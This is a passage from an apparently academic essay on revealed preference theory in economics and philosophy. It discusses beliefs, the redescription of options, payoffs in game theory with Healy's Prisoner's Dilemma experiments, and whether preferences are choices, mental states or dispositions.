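Beliefs about other people cause the same problem. In another of Guala's examples, Tony gives nothing towards the neighbourhood Christmas fair because he expects nobody else to give, although he is sorry that there will be no fair. Vincent gives nothing because he hates Christmas fairs. If the neighbours started giving, we would expect Tony to join in and Vincent to keep his money.

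Alexander Rosenberg and Daniel Hausman had already made the general argument behind these cases. People's actions depend on both their preferences and their beliefs, so different preferences can lead to the same act, and the same preferences can lead to different acts. Beck's example is a diner who orders falafel because she wants something vegetarian. If she thought the falafel contained meat, she would order something else, though her preferences would be the same. A complete record of her choices is therefore not a complete record of her preferences, as it would be if preferences were nothing but choices. Beck adds that many economic models contain a probability function for the agent's beliefs alongside the utility function. If the utility function simply described choices, the probability function would be redundant.

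Inferring beliefs from behaviour requires knowing the agent's preferences. If we know that Tony prefers Vesuvio, we can infer from his going to Bella Napoli that he thinks Vesuvio is closed. If we know he thinks Vesuvio is open, we can infer that he prefers Bella Napoli. The second inference starts from the kind of belief the first was meant to establish, and Guala sees no satisfactory way out of this circle for a strict behaviourist. Savage's theorem derives beliefs and utilities together from a single ranking of acts, but it assumes we already know which outcome the agent thinks each act would have in each state.

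In *Objects of revealed preference*, Schwarz (2019) offers a narrower defence of the original theory, suggesting that the ordinal version avoids the problem because it stipulates that agents know which goods their choices will get them. This is a fair point about the model, but it doesn't help with Tony, because we can apply the model to him only if he knows which goods his choices will get him.

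### Describing options as the agent sees them

An obvious repair is to include beliefs in the circumstances of choice. "Tony prefers Vesuvio" would then mean that he chooses Vesuvio when he believes both restaurants are open. Guala thinks this is sensible and scientifically correct but defeats the behaviourist's purpose, which was to do without psychological concepts such as belief.

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts the repair and denies that it defeats anything important. In her view, the argument from belief shows only that revealed preference theorists need a "limited mentalism" about options. An economist has to consult the agent's beliefs to say what she is choosing between. Once the options are settled, a preference can still be nothing more than a pattern in what she does or would choose. As Beck reports them, Thoma places two conditions on how we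 describe the options:

- The description must be consistent with what the agent believes about the nature and consequences of the actions open to her, provided that those beliefs don't contradict one another.
- The description must include any feature she perceives that affects her choices. A feature affects her choices if, in some situation, she would choose differently depending on whether she believed it was present.

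Sam believed that she was eating avocado cream, so we should describe her option as eating avocado cream. Her act then reveals a preference for that option, which leads to the right predictions about both avocado and wasabi. Tony believed that he couldn't eat at Vesuvio, so Vesuvio was not one of his options, and his choice reveals nothing about how he ranks the two restaurants. The description has to include whether a restaurant is open, because that changes where he eats, but it can leave out the colour of the tablecloths if that would never make a difference to him.

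Guala's complaint has less force against Thoma than against a strict behaviourist, because she wants to avoid commitments about the motives and mental processes that produce a choice, not to remove all psychology from economics. According to Beck, Thoma thinks this approach keeps a clear boundary between economics and psychology, protects economic models from doubts about particular psychological theories, and lets the same model apply to agents who reach their decisions in different ways. She can keep all of these advantages and still ask what Tony believes. In a companion paper, *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma argues that even people who want to explain choices by everyday beliefs and desires should interpret preference behaviourally, partly because of how finely decision theory has to divide up the options.

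### Does limited mentalism stay limited?

Hausman objects that on Thoma's account, the options are no longer observable. Vincent chose to eat at Bella Napoli when he could have eaten at Vesuvio, and Tony chose to eat there when he couldn't have, so on her account they made different choices. But someone watching the door sees both men do the same thing. To find out which choice each man made, we need to know what he believes, and Hausman argues that we usually work this out by assuming something about what he wants.

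He concedes that Thoma can answer that economists don't need a theory of how to attribute beliefs, because they can just ask Tony. But much of the appeal of choice data was that anyone could observe it. An economist who is willing to ask Tony whether he thought Vesuvio was open has lost one reason for refusing to ask which restaurant he likes better.

Hausman's other objection concerns hypothetical choice, which Thoma's account needs. Most people have never faced most of the choices about which we want to attribute preferences to them. Suppose we said that someone prefers toast to bran flakes if she never chooses bran flakes when toast is available. A woman who has never been offered both would then count as preferring each to the other. So we have to ask what she would choose if she were offered both. But Hausman says that a hypothetical choice is only a prediction. To predict that Tony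 would go to Vesuvio if he thought it was open, we must attribute to him a present disposition that this belief would trigger. Hausman concludes that such a disposition is already a mentalist preference.

The last step seems unjustified. Someone may be disposed to blush when she believes people are staring at her, but that disposition isn't a state of mind just because a belief triggers it. Hausman has a stronger case that Tony's preference for Vesuvio is a fact about Tony before he acts, and so can't be part of the record of what he has done.

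Beck challenges Thoma's requirement to include the features that affect choice. The natural explanation for why these features matter and others don't is that the agent's preferences track them. Sam cares whether the green paste is avocado but not what the spoon is made of. Roberto Fumagalli explicitly proposes that a factor may go into the description of an option if we can show that the agent's preferences track it. Beck argues that if Fumagalli's rule and Thoma's pick out the same features, they differ only in wording, and Thoma is using the information about motives that she wanted to avoid.

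Thoma has a partial answer. We could vary what Sam believes about the paste and watch what she does, which would show that the feature matters without any claim about why. Beck would still want to know why the rule works, but we can use a rule without explaining it. His objection is stronger in practice, because nobody can run such trials for every feature of every option. A modeller has to guess which features Sam would respond to, and will base that guess on ideas about what she cares about.

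Schwarz doubts that the requirement to fit the agent's beliefs is clear. Someone knows that one cup holds water and another holds petrol, but she is wrong about which is which and picks up the petrol. "Taking a cup of water" and "taking a cup of petrol" seem consistent with her beliefs about her options, but if we describe her options that way, we will conclude that she prefers petrol. We can avoid this by describing each cup as she believes it to be.

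It is harder to infer someone's preferences when she is merely unsure. Suppose she can take a banana or something that looks like an apple but may be made of wax. Let a real apple have a utility of 1 for her, the banana 0.6 and a wax apple 0. If she gives probability p to the apple being real, taking it has an expected utility of p, so she takes it if p is above 0.6. She takes the apple at 0.7 and the banana at 0.5. Her preferences are the same in both cases, and she has no false belief that we could correct for. If we only see her take the banana, we can't tell whether she doubted the apple was real or is very fond of bananas.

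Savage's framework can represent this kind of doubt. It treats taking the apple as a rule that yields a real apple in states where the thing is an apple and a wax one in states where it is wax. But we can also write down a rule that doesn't correspond to anything she can do, such as one that yields an apple if the thing is real and a banana if it is wax. Schwarz argues that to explain why only the first rule represents her act, we need a description of the act that fits every state she considers possible, such as "taking the thing that looks like an apple". "Taking the apple" won't work, because it rules out wax. Sometimes there may be no suitable description. For example, if she thinks there is a small chance that her arms have just become paralysed, she can't be sure of taking anything.

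So mentalism about options has to include the agent's degrees of belief and how she identifies her own acts, not just the facts she has got wrong.

### When the menu changes the choice

Some choices violate the usual axioms even though the chooser is neither mistaken nor unsure. In Amartya Sen's best-known example, one apple is left in the fruit basket at a dinner table, and a polite guest takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. If x is taking nothing, y is taking that apple and z is taking another apple, she chooses x from {x, y} and y from {x, y, z}. Adding z reverses her choice between x and y, which violates the weak axiom, though few people would call her irrational.

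Luce and Raiffa had described a similar case in 1957. A customer orders chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also offers frog's legs. One explanation is that he thinks a restaurant serving frog's legs probably has a good kitchen, so he expects the steak to be better. This is the argument from belief again, and Thoma's approach handles it easily by describing the option he first declined as steak from a kitchen he had doubts about.

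The apple case is different because a second apple in the basket gives the guest no information about the first. It changes what she would be doing by taking the first apple, since taking an apple is rude only if it is the last one.

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) concluded from cases like this that the idea in his title is "essentially confused". He argued that we can't tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Two sentences can contradict each other because of what they mean, but two acts of reaching for fruit can do so only if we add something about what the person was trying to do. The guest's choices conflict if she wanted as much fruit as possible, but not if she wanted an apple and was unwilling to be rude to get it. Sen also argued that the idea of purely internal consistency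 is bizarre in a chapter titled *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*

If Sen is right, even a test of GARP assumes something about what people value. When Choi and colleagues scored Dutch adults for consistency, they assumed that participants cared only about the points in the two accounts. A participant who alternated between the accounts because she liked variety could have scored badly even though she was doing what she wanted.

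We can make the guest's choices consistent by describing her options more finely, so that "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple when another is left" are different alternatives. Both choices then fit a ranking in which she prefers taking an apple when another is left to taking nothing, and taking nothing to taking the last apple. Thoma's conditions call for the same redescription, because the guest believes that the apple is the last one and would choose differently if she didn't. The economist Kenneth Arrow, whom Hausman quotes in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, likewise held that the description of an option must include "everything that matters to the agent".

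### Redescription without limit

The philosopher John Broome saw a danger in redescribing outcomes to make a person's preferences consistent. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, retells Broome's story of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he chooses mountaineering over staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. Choosing Rome over the mountains feels cultured to him rather than cowardly. His preferences are circular, but if we treat staying at home as a coward and staying at home without cowardice as different outcomes, he has an ordinary ranking of four outcomes.

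Filipović contrasts him with Herb, who is choosing between shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen and cares only about his return. Herb likes the idea of investing in Fiat when the alternative is Renault, but hates it when the alternative is Volkswagen. The manoeuvre that worked for Ana's circle of drinks also works for Herb, even though his preferences look plainly confused. In the table, ">" means "is preferred to".

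| | Original preferences | After redescription |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maurice | Home > Rome > mountains > home | Home without cowardice > Rome > mountains > home with cowardice |
| Herb | Fiat > Renault > Volkswagen > Fiat | Fiat offered with Renault > Renault > Volkswagen > Fiat offered with Volkswagen |
| Anyone | A > B > C > A | A offered with B > B > C > A offered with C |

If this is always allowed, transitivity requires nothing of anyone.

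The weak axiom becomes empty in the same way. If every option includes the menu it came from, no option ever appears on two menus, so no choices can violate the axiom. Even the man who bought (4,1) and then (1,4) counts as consistent, and we can no longer predict anything from his past purchases. Schwarz imagines someone who prefers taking an apple on a Monday afternoon in Paris, when the alternative is a banana, to taking a banana in the same circumstances. At that level of detail, he says, the method of inferring utilities from choices "breaks down completely". Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that people care only about bundles of goods. This gives the axioms content again but misdescribes the guest who leaves the last apple.

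Broome's own target was a view of rationality that Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, calls moderate Humeanism, after David Hume. It holds that no preference is irrational on its own, though preferences can be irrational in combination, so rationality requires only consistency. If redescription can make any preferences consistent, someone who holds this view can't call any pattern of preferences irrational.

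### Where to stop

Broome limits redescription by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, people may distinguish outcomes however they like but must be indifferent between those that don't differ in such a way. Filipović explains that Broome ties the relevant differences to how good an outcome is. If refusing the mountains really is cowardly, that makes staying at home worse, so Maurice may treat staying at home after refusing them as a separate outcome. Fiat isn't a worse investment when Volkswagen is next to it on a list, so Herb may not treat choosing Fiat from that list as a separate outcome.

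A moderate Humean can't accept this test, because it means that reason forbids some preferences outright. The test is also hard to apply. In a variation by Filipović, Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly watching it after turning down real ones. We would have to decide whether feeling silly makes staying at home worse in the way that cowardice does. It is hard to see how to do that without first deciding whether it is reasonable for him to care about feeling silly, which the test was supposed to settle.

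James Dreier tried to save the Humean view by asking about preferences that no one could act on. Suppose Maurice compares mountaineering with "staying at home when the alternative is Rome". He can't face this choice, because if mountaineering is on offer, the alternative to home isn't Rome. But he can imagine it by asking whether he would rather stay at home if there were nothing cowardly about it. If he would, his ranking of four outcomes is genuine and transitive. If he wouldn't, his preferences are intransitive even after redescription, so transitivity still rules out some preferences.

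Filipović replies that Herb passes this test too. Fiat seems a good investment to him next to Renault, so he can sincerely say that he prefers Fiat in that setting to Volkswagen. Mamou argues that the test also fails people who deserve to pass. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but for a different reason. She loves skiing and loves Rome even more, but if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, she gets homesick. She has no tendency to prefer home to the mountains in any setting, so she fails the question we put to Maurice, though her reasons seem just as good as his. A natural fix is to ask her about Rome instead, since she sees that option in two ways. Mamou objects to fixes of this kind because people would have to check many imaginary comparisons before they could claim to be rational. That may overstate the burden, since only people whose choices form a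 circle would need to check anything.

Mamou thinks this problem falls outside decision theory. Anyone who uses a decision model assumes that it includes everything the agent cares about. For example, someone who models bets on the colour of a ball with only sums of money as outcomes assumes that the gambler doesn't also enjoy seeing a red ball. Maurice can say that three outcomes capture everything he cares about or that four do, but not both. His preferences are intransitive, and therefore irrational, if three are enough, but not if he needs four. Choosing between the two would require a separate theory of representation.

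This stops people from switching descriptions whenever it suits them, but it doesn't resolve Herb's case. As Filipović points out, Herb cares which shares appear side by side, so the longer list is the complete one for him. To reject that list, the theory of representation would need a standard beyond what Herb cares about, which would bring us back to something like Broome's.

Filipović thinks a limit on redescribing options will allow nearly everything if it depends on the agent's own interests, because the interests that make the preferences circular also give the agent a reason to split one of the options. Any other limit needs a substantive theory of what people may rationally care about. He suggests that we stop redescribing options and accept that rationality requires transitivity in some domains but not in others. Maurice's preferences could then be both intransitive and rational,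 while Herb, who is only trying to earn a return, would presumably still be at fault. But someone would have to say which domains require transitivity, and this may need much the same judgements about what it is reasonable to care about.

An economist who only wants to predict choices can use a looser standard for describing options, because a description only has to help her predict. "Taking the last apple" is useful because it applies on other evenings and lets us expect that the guest will also leave the last pear. "Taking the apple on this particular evening" fits the guest's behaviour equally well but predicts nothing. Herb's strange ranking passes this predictive test as long as he goes on disliking Fiat whenever it is next to Volkswagen. Thoma's conditions would require us to include Fiat's position next to Volkswagen in the description, because it affects what he buys. This is not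 a defect for the economist, since a behavioural preference does not imply that Herb is being sensible.

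## Can the payoffs in a game be defined by what the players choose?

The dinner guest gets an apple by taking one, but in a game, what each person gets also depends on what the others do. A model of a game therefore has to include utilities for outcomes that no player can bring about alone, and these are harder to build from choices.

A strategy is a player's plan for what to do in every position she might face, and a payoff is a player's utility for an outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players, Adam and Eve, each choose once between Dove (cooperate) and Hawk (defect) without knowing the other's choice. In each cell, Adam's payoff comes first.

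| | Eve plays Dove | Eve plays Hawk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adam plays Dove | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Adam plays Hawk | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Eve plays Dove, Adam gets 4 from Hawk and 3 from Dove. If she plays Hawk, he gets 2 from Hawk and 1 from Dove. Hawk is better for him whatever she does, so game theorists say it strictly dominates Dove. The same is true for Eve. But if both play Hawk, they get 2 each, and they would get 3 each if both played Dove.

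The payoffs are supposed to include everything Adam cares about, not just money, so if he would feel guilty about exploiting Eve, the modeller should already have lowered his payoff of 4. This is the usual answer to people who say that Adam and Eve might cooperate out of decency. Binmore's account of payoffs is a stronger version of this answer.

### Binmore's construction

Binmore starts with an empty table and fills it in by asking what Adam would do. Lehtinen quotes the argument from Binmore's textbook *Playing for Real* (2007):

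1. What would Adam do if he knew that Eve had chosen Dove? We are told that he would choose Hawk, so we give him a larger payoff for Hawk against Dove than for Dove against Dove, say 4 and 3.
2. What would he do if he knew that she had chosen Hawk? Again he would choose Hawk, so we give him a larger payoff for Hawk against Hawk than for Dove against Hawk, say 2 and 1.
3. His choice doesn't depend on what he knows about hers. If he is consistent, he will therefore play Hawk whatever he guesses she will do.

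On this account, we would commit the causal utility fallacy if we said that Adam plays Hawk because it has the higher payoff. We would also have to conclude, if someone played Dove in what we took to be a Prisoner's Dilemma, that the game wasn't a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The last step needs more than the answers to the two questions. It goes from what Adam does when he knows Eve's move to what he does when he doesn't. If p is his degree of belief that she will play Dove, the expected payoffs are

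Hawk: 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2p + 2

Dove: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 2p + 1

Hawk's expected utility is 1 higher than Dove's whatever p is, as long as p is the same whichever strategy Adam considers. So Adam will play Hawk if he maximises expected utility. Lehtinen agrees that he should play Hawk, but thinks the reason is that we have assumed he is rational. Someone could have these payoffs and still play Dove, by failing to act on them.

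### Modelling a game and analysing it

Lehtinen's criticism uses a distinction from Binmore's own *Playing Fair* (1994) between modelling a game and analysing it. Modelling means writing down the strategies, the payoffs and what each player knows. Analysing means using the payoffs and a solution concept (a rule such as "nobody plays a strictly dominated strategy") to work out what the players will do. Binmore insists that nobody should change the payoffs during the analysis, so any sympathy or commitment that matters to a player should go in at the modelling stage. Sen has a different view of commitment.

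Lehtinen accepts this rule but thinks it has nothing to do with revealed preference. If we took Adam's payoffs from his choices in the game, we would have to know what he does before we could write the game down, and there would be nothing left to analyse. Any choices that define the payoffs must therefore be made outside the game.

Lehtinen also argues that we couldn't derive the payoffs from choices made in the game. One reason is that the theory predicts only equilibrium play, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. If the table is right and the players behave as predicted, we will only see both of them play Hawk and will have no observations for the other three cells. Real players do sometimes choose Dove, but Binmore can't use those choices to fill in the table, because he thinks people who choose Dove are playing a different game.

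The other reason is that players never choose among all the outcomes, because Adam chooses only a row and Eve only a column. The problem is clearer in a game where Adam moves first and Eve sees his move before replying. The payoffs are Lehtinen's, with the outcomes relabelled.

| Adam's move | Outcomes Eve can choose between | Adam's payoffs | Eve's payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | A or B | 2 or 0 | 4 or 3 |
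| Right | C or D | 3 or 0 | 2 or 3 |

Adam's favourite outcome is C, which he can reach only by going right. But if he goes right, Eve will choose D and he will get 0. If he goes left, she will choose A and he will get 2, so he goes left. Anyone who inferred his preferences from the result would wrongly conclude that he prefers A to C. Like Tony, who ate at Bella Napoli because he thought Vesuvio was closed, Adam is acting on a belief about what he can get. Eve never has to choose between A and C, so her choices can't show which of the two she prefers.

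### Outcomes only the other player can bring about

Hausman (2015) points out in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously* that the game gives each player preferences about what the other does. Adam gets 3 or 4 if Eve plays Dove and 1 or 2 if she plays Hawk, so he prefers her to play Dove. He can't choose her move, so this preference can't be a pattern in his choices in the game.

The answers to Binmore's two questions don't reveal this preference either. They show that 4 is more than 3 and that 2 is more than 1, but they don't compare one pair with the other. We could instead give Adam 2 and 1 when Eve plays Dove, and 4 and 3 when she plays Hawk. He would answer both questions the same way, and Hawk would still be dominant. But if Eve's payoffs followed the same pattern, both players would get their best outcome by playing Hawk, and there would be no dilemma.

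*Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) describes a coordination game with the same gap. Two players each choose a or b. Both like it best if they both choose a, next best if they both choose b, and least if their choices don't match. A player's actions can reveal that she prefers matching to not matching, but not that she prefers matching on a to matching on b, because she can't control the other player's choice. Yet economists would call matching on b the worse equilibrium, since both players would be better off matching on a. Economists can say this only if they know how the players rank two outcomes that neither player can choose between.

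Rubinstein and Salant conclude that economists need to separate mental preferences from choice. Mental preferences are a person's attitudes to things, including matters she can't control, such as which season is nicest or what she would do as emperor of Rome. If her choices are consistent, they also fit a ranking, which Rubinstein and Salant call her behavioural preferences. The two rankings can differ, although economists usually assume they are the same. For example, someone with two candidates' files on her desk may pick whichever is on top without reading either. If the files are in alphabetical order, an observer who thinks she is comparing candidates will conclude that she prefers candidate A to B.

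Rubinstein and Salant object to assuming that the chosen option is always the preferred one, not to inferring things from choices. Suppose a traveller first rules out any hotel that costs more than another with more stars, then applies a further rule to the rest. She may reject one hotel for another in a long list but reverse that choice in a shorter list, because the hotel that ruled out the first is missing. We can still work out her procedure from enough of her choices, but only if we have the right kind of procedure in mind. Likewise, to infer payoffs from how people play a game, we have to assume a solution concept.

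### Choosing outside the game

Binmore has a good reply to much of this, which is that game theorists start from people's behaviour in "one-person decision problems". We can take Eve out of the game and let Adam choose between what he would get if both played Dove and what he would get if both played Hawk. His choice gives us the comparison missing from the two questions. His choices between sure outcomes and gambles then let us assign numbers to all four cells. The analysis isn't empty, because it uses choices made in one setting to predict choices in another.

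Lehtinen accepts that payoffs can describe what players would choose in such situations, but objects to using those choices to argue that Adam will play Hawk. Adam doesn't know Eve's move when he plays, so asking what he would do if he knew it changes the game. Lehtinen says that if we may do that, we may also ask Adam to choose between both players playing Dove and both playing Hawk, and he would choose Dove. This part of the criticism seems too strong, because Adam can't get from one of those outcomes to the other by changing only his own move, so his preference between them gives him no reason to play Dove. Binmore's questions hold Eve's move fixed, and if Hawk is better for Adam whichever move she makes, he has a reason to play it.

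*Epistemic Experiments* (Healy, 2024) shows that the outside measurements are practical, at least when the outcomes are sums of money. Participants considered an outcome such as "you get $5 and they get $10" and reported what chance of both people getting $20, rather than both getting nothing, they would find equally good. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, that chance is their utility for the outcome, and it reflects their concern for the other person as well as their attitude to risk. Healy used a similar method to measure how likely participants thought their opponent was to make each move.

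The method assumes that an outcome is worth the same to a player inside the game and outside it. Suppose Adam plays Dove, Eve plays Hawk, and he gets $1 while she gets $15. Outside the game, he can tell us how he feels about an experimenter giving him $1 and her $15. Inside it, he gets $1 because he trusted her and she took advantage of him. If he minds betrayal, he may find this much worse.

We could describe the outcome more finely, as we did with the last apple, and call it "$1 after being betrayed". But then we can't offer it to him outside the game, because nobody there can betray him. Hausman has a similar example about Darcy, who prefers that Elizabeth accept his marriage proposal. No experimenter could let Darcy choose between her accepting and her refusing, because he wants Elizabeth herself to decide to accept.

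Healy conjectures that no honest experiment with real incentives can measure such payoffs. To reward people for reporting truthfully how much they value playing Dove, the experimenter would sometimes have to make them play it. If their opponents knew this, they would change their expectations, and the game would no longer be the same.

Some evidence suggests that the setting matters. Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, discusses a simple bargaining experiment. A proposer can split a sum equally or offer to keep 90% of it. If he makes the unequal offer, the responder can accept her 10% or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. Many responders reject it. But Weibull guesses that most people would take the 10% if they chose between the same two outcomes with a passive partner who hadn't proposed anything. In a related experiment by Armin Falk and colleagues, how often responders rejected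 an offer depended on what else the proposer could have offered. Weibull expects that more responders would accept 10% if the proposer's only alternative had been to keep everything.

An essay on Econlib (2013) describes an even larger difference. In one experiment, 67% of people chose $25 for themselves and $15 for someone else over $40 for themselves and nothing for the other person. In another, 97% kept the whole $40. The experiments differed in what led up to the decision. The alternatives also differed, so the comparison is rough. It would still be rash to assign "$40 for me, $0 for you" a single utility and use it in both experiments.

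Binmore would describe outcomes as states of mind, so that having an umbrella on a sunny day is a different outcome from having one on a wet day. Lehtinen replies that a theorist can probably guess how people feel about umbrellas, but will find it much harder to guess how much a player minds that someone else's uncooperative choice caused her gain or loss. The payoffs may still exist, but the theorist can't find them without psychological knowledge.

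We might try to measure preferences without leaving the game. Experimenters sometimes ask players how they would reply to each possible move, but according to *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method I*, this can lead to different conclusions from watching people respond to actual moves. Weibull suggests asking people which whole course of play they would like to happen, including the other player's moves. That covers betrayal, and it would even cover Darcy. However, people who answer this question are reporting what they want, not making a choice.

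Weibull also notes that one player's ranking may depend on the other's. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two people will divide some money. Each most wants to divide it equally if the other would do the same, and otherwise most wants to take 90%. There are then two stable sets of payoffs, one generous and one selfish. In other cases there may be none, for example if a younger brother always adopts his older brother's ranking and the older brother always wants his to be different. When rankings depend on each other, it isn't enough to measure each player separately and put the results in a table.

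### What cooperation in the laboratory shows

An experimenter controls the moves, the information and the money, which Weibull together calls the "game protocol". This protocol becomes a game only when we add the players' preferences. So people who cooperate when the money follows the pattern of a Prisoner's Dilemma may not be playing one, because their payoffs may differ from those the modeller wrote down. Or they may be playing one and acting against their own preferences.

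If we explain every unexpected choice by saying we got the payoffs wrong, no behaviour can count against the theory. Binmore sees this danger with backward induction, which means working out the last move of a game first and reasoning back to the start. If we may fill in the payoffs after seeing what the players choose, he writes, "it then becomes a tautology that backward induction holds". Lehtinen asks why the same argument should be acceptable for dominant strategies.

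Healy measured utilities separately, so he could check both explanations. In his experiment, 150 people played a dilemma that paid $10 each if both cooperated and $5 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player got $15 and the other got $1. About 30% cooperated. The table shows what the 45 cooperators had reported about their own preferences.

| Reported preference | Share of all participants | Cooperated in line with their reports | Cooperated against their reports |
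| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defect whatever the other does | 68.0% | 0 | 18 |
| Do what the other does | 19.7% | 15 | 3 |
| Cooperate whatever the other does | 9.5% | 8 | 0 |
| Do the opposite of the other | 2.7% | 1 | 0 |

For 24 of the 45, cooperating was the best choice given their reported utilities and beliefs. They were not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a modeller who used the dollar amounts as payoffs would have been wrong about them. The other 21 chose against their reported utilities and beliefs. For 18 of these, the reported utilities made defecting at least as good as cooperating, whatever the opponent did, so a mistaken belief about the opponent cannot explain their choice.

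Healy's preferred explanation is that these people valued cooperating itself, apart from who got what. His measurements covered only the money, so they would miss this. If he is right, the payoffs were wrong for this group too. But some of the 18 may have been careless. Of the 14 people who reported that cooperating was better whatever the other player did, six defected, and a taste for cooperating can't explain that. The measurements don't seem to have caused the cooperation, because a third of the 60 people who played without them also cooperated.

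Healy also ran a version in which one player moved first and the other saw the move before choosing. This is close to asking real people Binmore's questions. All 20 players who saw their partner defect defected too. Of the 12 who saw their partner cooperate, eight cooperated. Under Binmore's method, those eight get a higher payoff for cooperating with a cooperator than for defecting against one, so they were not in a Prisoner's Dilemma either.

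Wrong payoffs explain even more in another of Healy's games, where two players take turns either stopping to take the larger share of a growing pot or passing. With selfish payoffs, backward induction implies that the first player should stop at once. When passing risked only $1, no pair in the final round stopped within the first three moves. In about 44% of the positions Healy examined, players had reported utilities that favoured passing whatever happened next, which gave selfish players a reason to pass too. When passing risked nearly everything, that share fell to about 9%, and 68% of first movers stopped immediately.

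Binmore has a different explanation for cooperation in the one-shot dilemma. He thinks inexperienced players may be unconsciously following a social norm that suits repeated encounters, and he points out that their behaviour changes markedly with practice. A utility function that includes concern for others might fit their first choices but fail to predict their later ones. As Lehtinen says, the norm is as much a psychological hypothesis as the concern for others. Healy's participants played the dilemma only once, so we can't use his data to decide between the two explanations. Measuring people's utilities repeatedly as they gain experience would help. If they cooperated less while their reported utilities stayed the same, their early cooperation would look more like a habit or a mistake than a preference the modeller had left out.

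## Is a preference a pattern of choice, a state of mind or a disposition?

Healy suggested, as a causal explanation, that some people cooperated because they valued cooperating. But if a preference is just a pattern of choice, this explanation is circular, because valuing cooperation just means choosing to cooperate.

If preferring the vegetarian dish is the same thing as choosing it, the preference can't be what led the diner to order it, because an event can't cause itself. Yet economists often cite preferences as causes of what people do. Beck calls this the argument from causality. Because of this argument and the argument from belief, most philosophers reject the behavioural interpretation, on which a model's preferences and utilities only describe actual or possible choices. The usual alternative is the mentalist interpretation, on which they stand for real states of mind that help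 to cause choices.

### Can one choice explain another?

A behaviourist can reply that a preference is a pattern of choices, so "Ana took tea because she prefers it" relates this choice to her other choices. One choice can cause another. In Beck's example, someone lights the stove because she has just turned on the gas.

But the choices that make up a preference don't seem to cause one another. Suppose Ana chooses tea over coffee. As the independence axiom requires, she also chooses a coin flip that gives her tea on heads and nothing on tails over one that gives her coffee on heads and nothing on tails. On a popular account of causation, one thing causes another if changing the first, and nothing else, would change the second. Now suppose Ana reaches for the tea but picks up the coffee by mistake. There is no reason to think she would then choose the coin flip for coffee. To change both choices,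 we would have to change whatever in Ana produces them, which is not itself a choice.

In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2019) replies that the argument from causality relies on the wrong view of explanation. She recommends the unificationist view, on which we explain things by bringing many of them under a few general patterns. A simple utility function that fits thousands of purchases at different prices would then explain them, even though it doesn't cause any of them. This avoids the circularity, but some people will want an explanation to identify causes. For example, a formula that generates a tide table unifies thousands of high tides without identifying the moon's gravity as their main cause.

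Vredenburgh later defends behavioural preferences in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences* (2023), arguing that they can be causes after all. She treats them as dispositions to choose in a certain way, and her main example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Two groups, which she calls dogs and cats, live on a grid. Each animal has a threshold, the minimum share of its neighbours that must belong to its own group. A dog with a threshold of 40% and eight neighbours stays when four of them are dogs. When only three are, it moves to the nearest empty space where its threshold would be met.

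If the groups are about the same size, thresholds below one-third leave them mixed and higher thresholds separate them. A town can therefore segregate even though nobody insists on being in the majority. Changing the thresholds changes the outcome, so the thresholds count as causes of it under the account of causation we applied to Ana.

The model doesn't include the residents' motives. Some may dislike the other group, while others may enjoy a mixed neighbourhood as long as 40% of the people in it are like them. Vredenburgh thinks this makes the behavioural explanation better than a psychological one, because the town would segregate either way. She gives two other conditions under which behavioural preferences explain well:

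- The disposition depends on the agent and her surroundings together. For example, traders may respond to prices that carry information none of them has worked out for themselves.
- The surroundings leave little room for individual psychology. A firm in a competitive market has to pursue profit to survive, whatever its managers feel.

Schelling's model is a good answer to the claim that behavioural preferences can never be causes, but it explains a pattern across a town. Vredenburgh accepts that psychological information often explains a single choice better, partly because knowing a person's reasons also helps us predict how she will choose among new options. So if a preference is only behavioural, "she chose it because she preferred it" is still a poor explanation of one diner's order.

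Motives also matter to anyone who wants to change the pattern. A campaign against prejudice might persuade residents who dislike their neighbours but have no effect on those who just want some familiar company. Vredenburgh suggests that a stable ideology could keep people moving in the same way even if their motives changed. This may be true of some towns and not others.

### Narrowing down the causes

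Beck also thinks that economists are better at explaining large sets of choices than single ones, but he takes this to support mentalism. When we attribute a utility function and degrees of belief to someone, we say that whatever produces her choices can produce the whole set. That rules out many possible mechanisms, but it doesn't identify which of the remaining ones produces her choices.

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit call this a program explanation. For example, boiling water cracks a flask because some fast molecule or other will break a bond in the glass, and we can say this without knowing which one does.

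Beck illustrates the point with Thoma's example of a woman who drinks coffee on an ordinary day but tea before an important meeting. Suppose we see her only on ordinary days. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea fits every choice we have seen, but it is false as a claim about what produces her choices, because it rules out a mechanism that responds to meetings. Beck argues that behaviourists can't offer program explanations, since they refuse to say anything about mechanisms.

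This works against someone who identifies preferences with observed choices, but less well against Thoma, who also counts what the woman would choose. She would choose tea before a meeting, so the function is wrong on Thoma's account too. And saying that someone would make a whole range of choices implies that something in her can produce them, so the two sides say almost the same thing about her.

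### Preferences as total evaluations

Mentalists still have to say what kind of mental state a preference is. Hausman says it is a "total subjective comparative evaluation". He reaches this view by asking what preferences would have to be like for economists' assumptions about them to be true. Economists assume that preferences are complete, transitive and fairly stable, that they don't vary with the context, and that they determine choices. The last assumption means that someone who knows what is available never picks one alternative when she prefers another.

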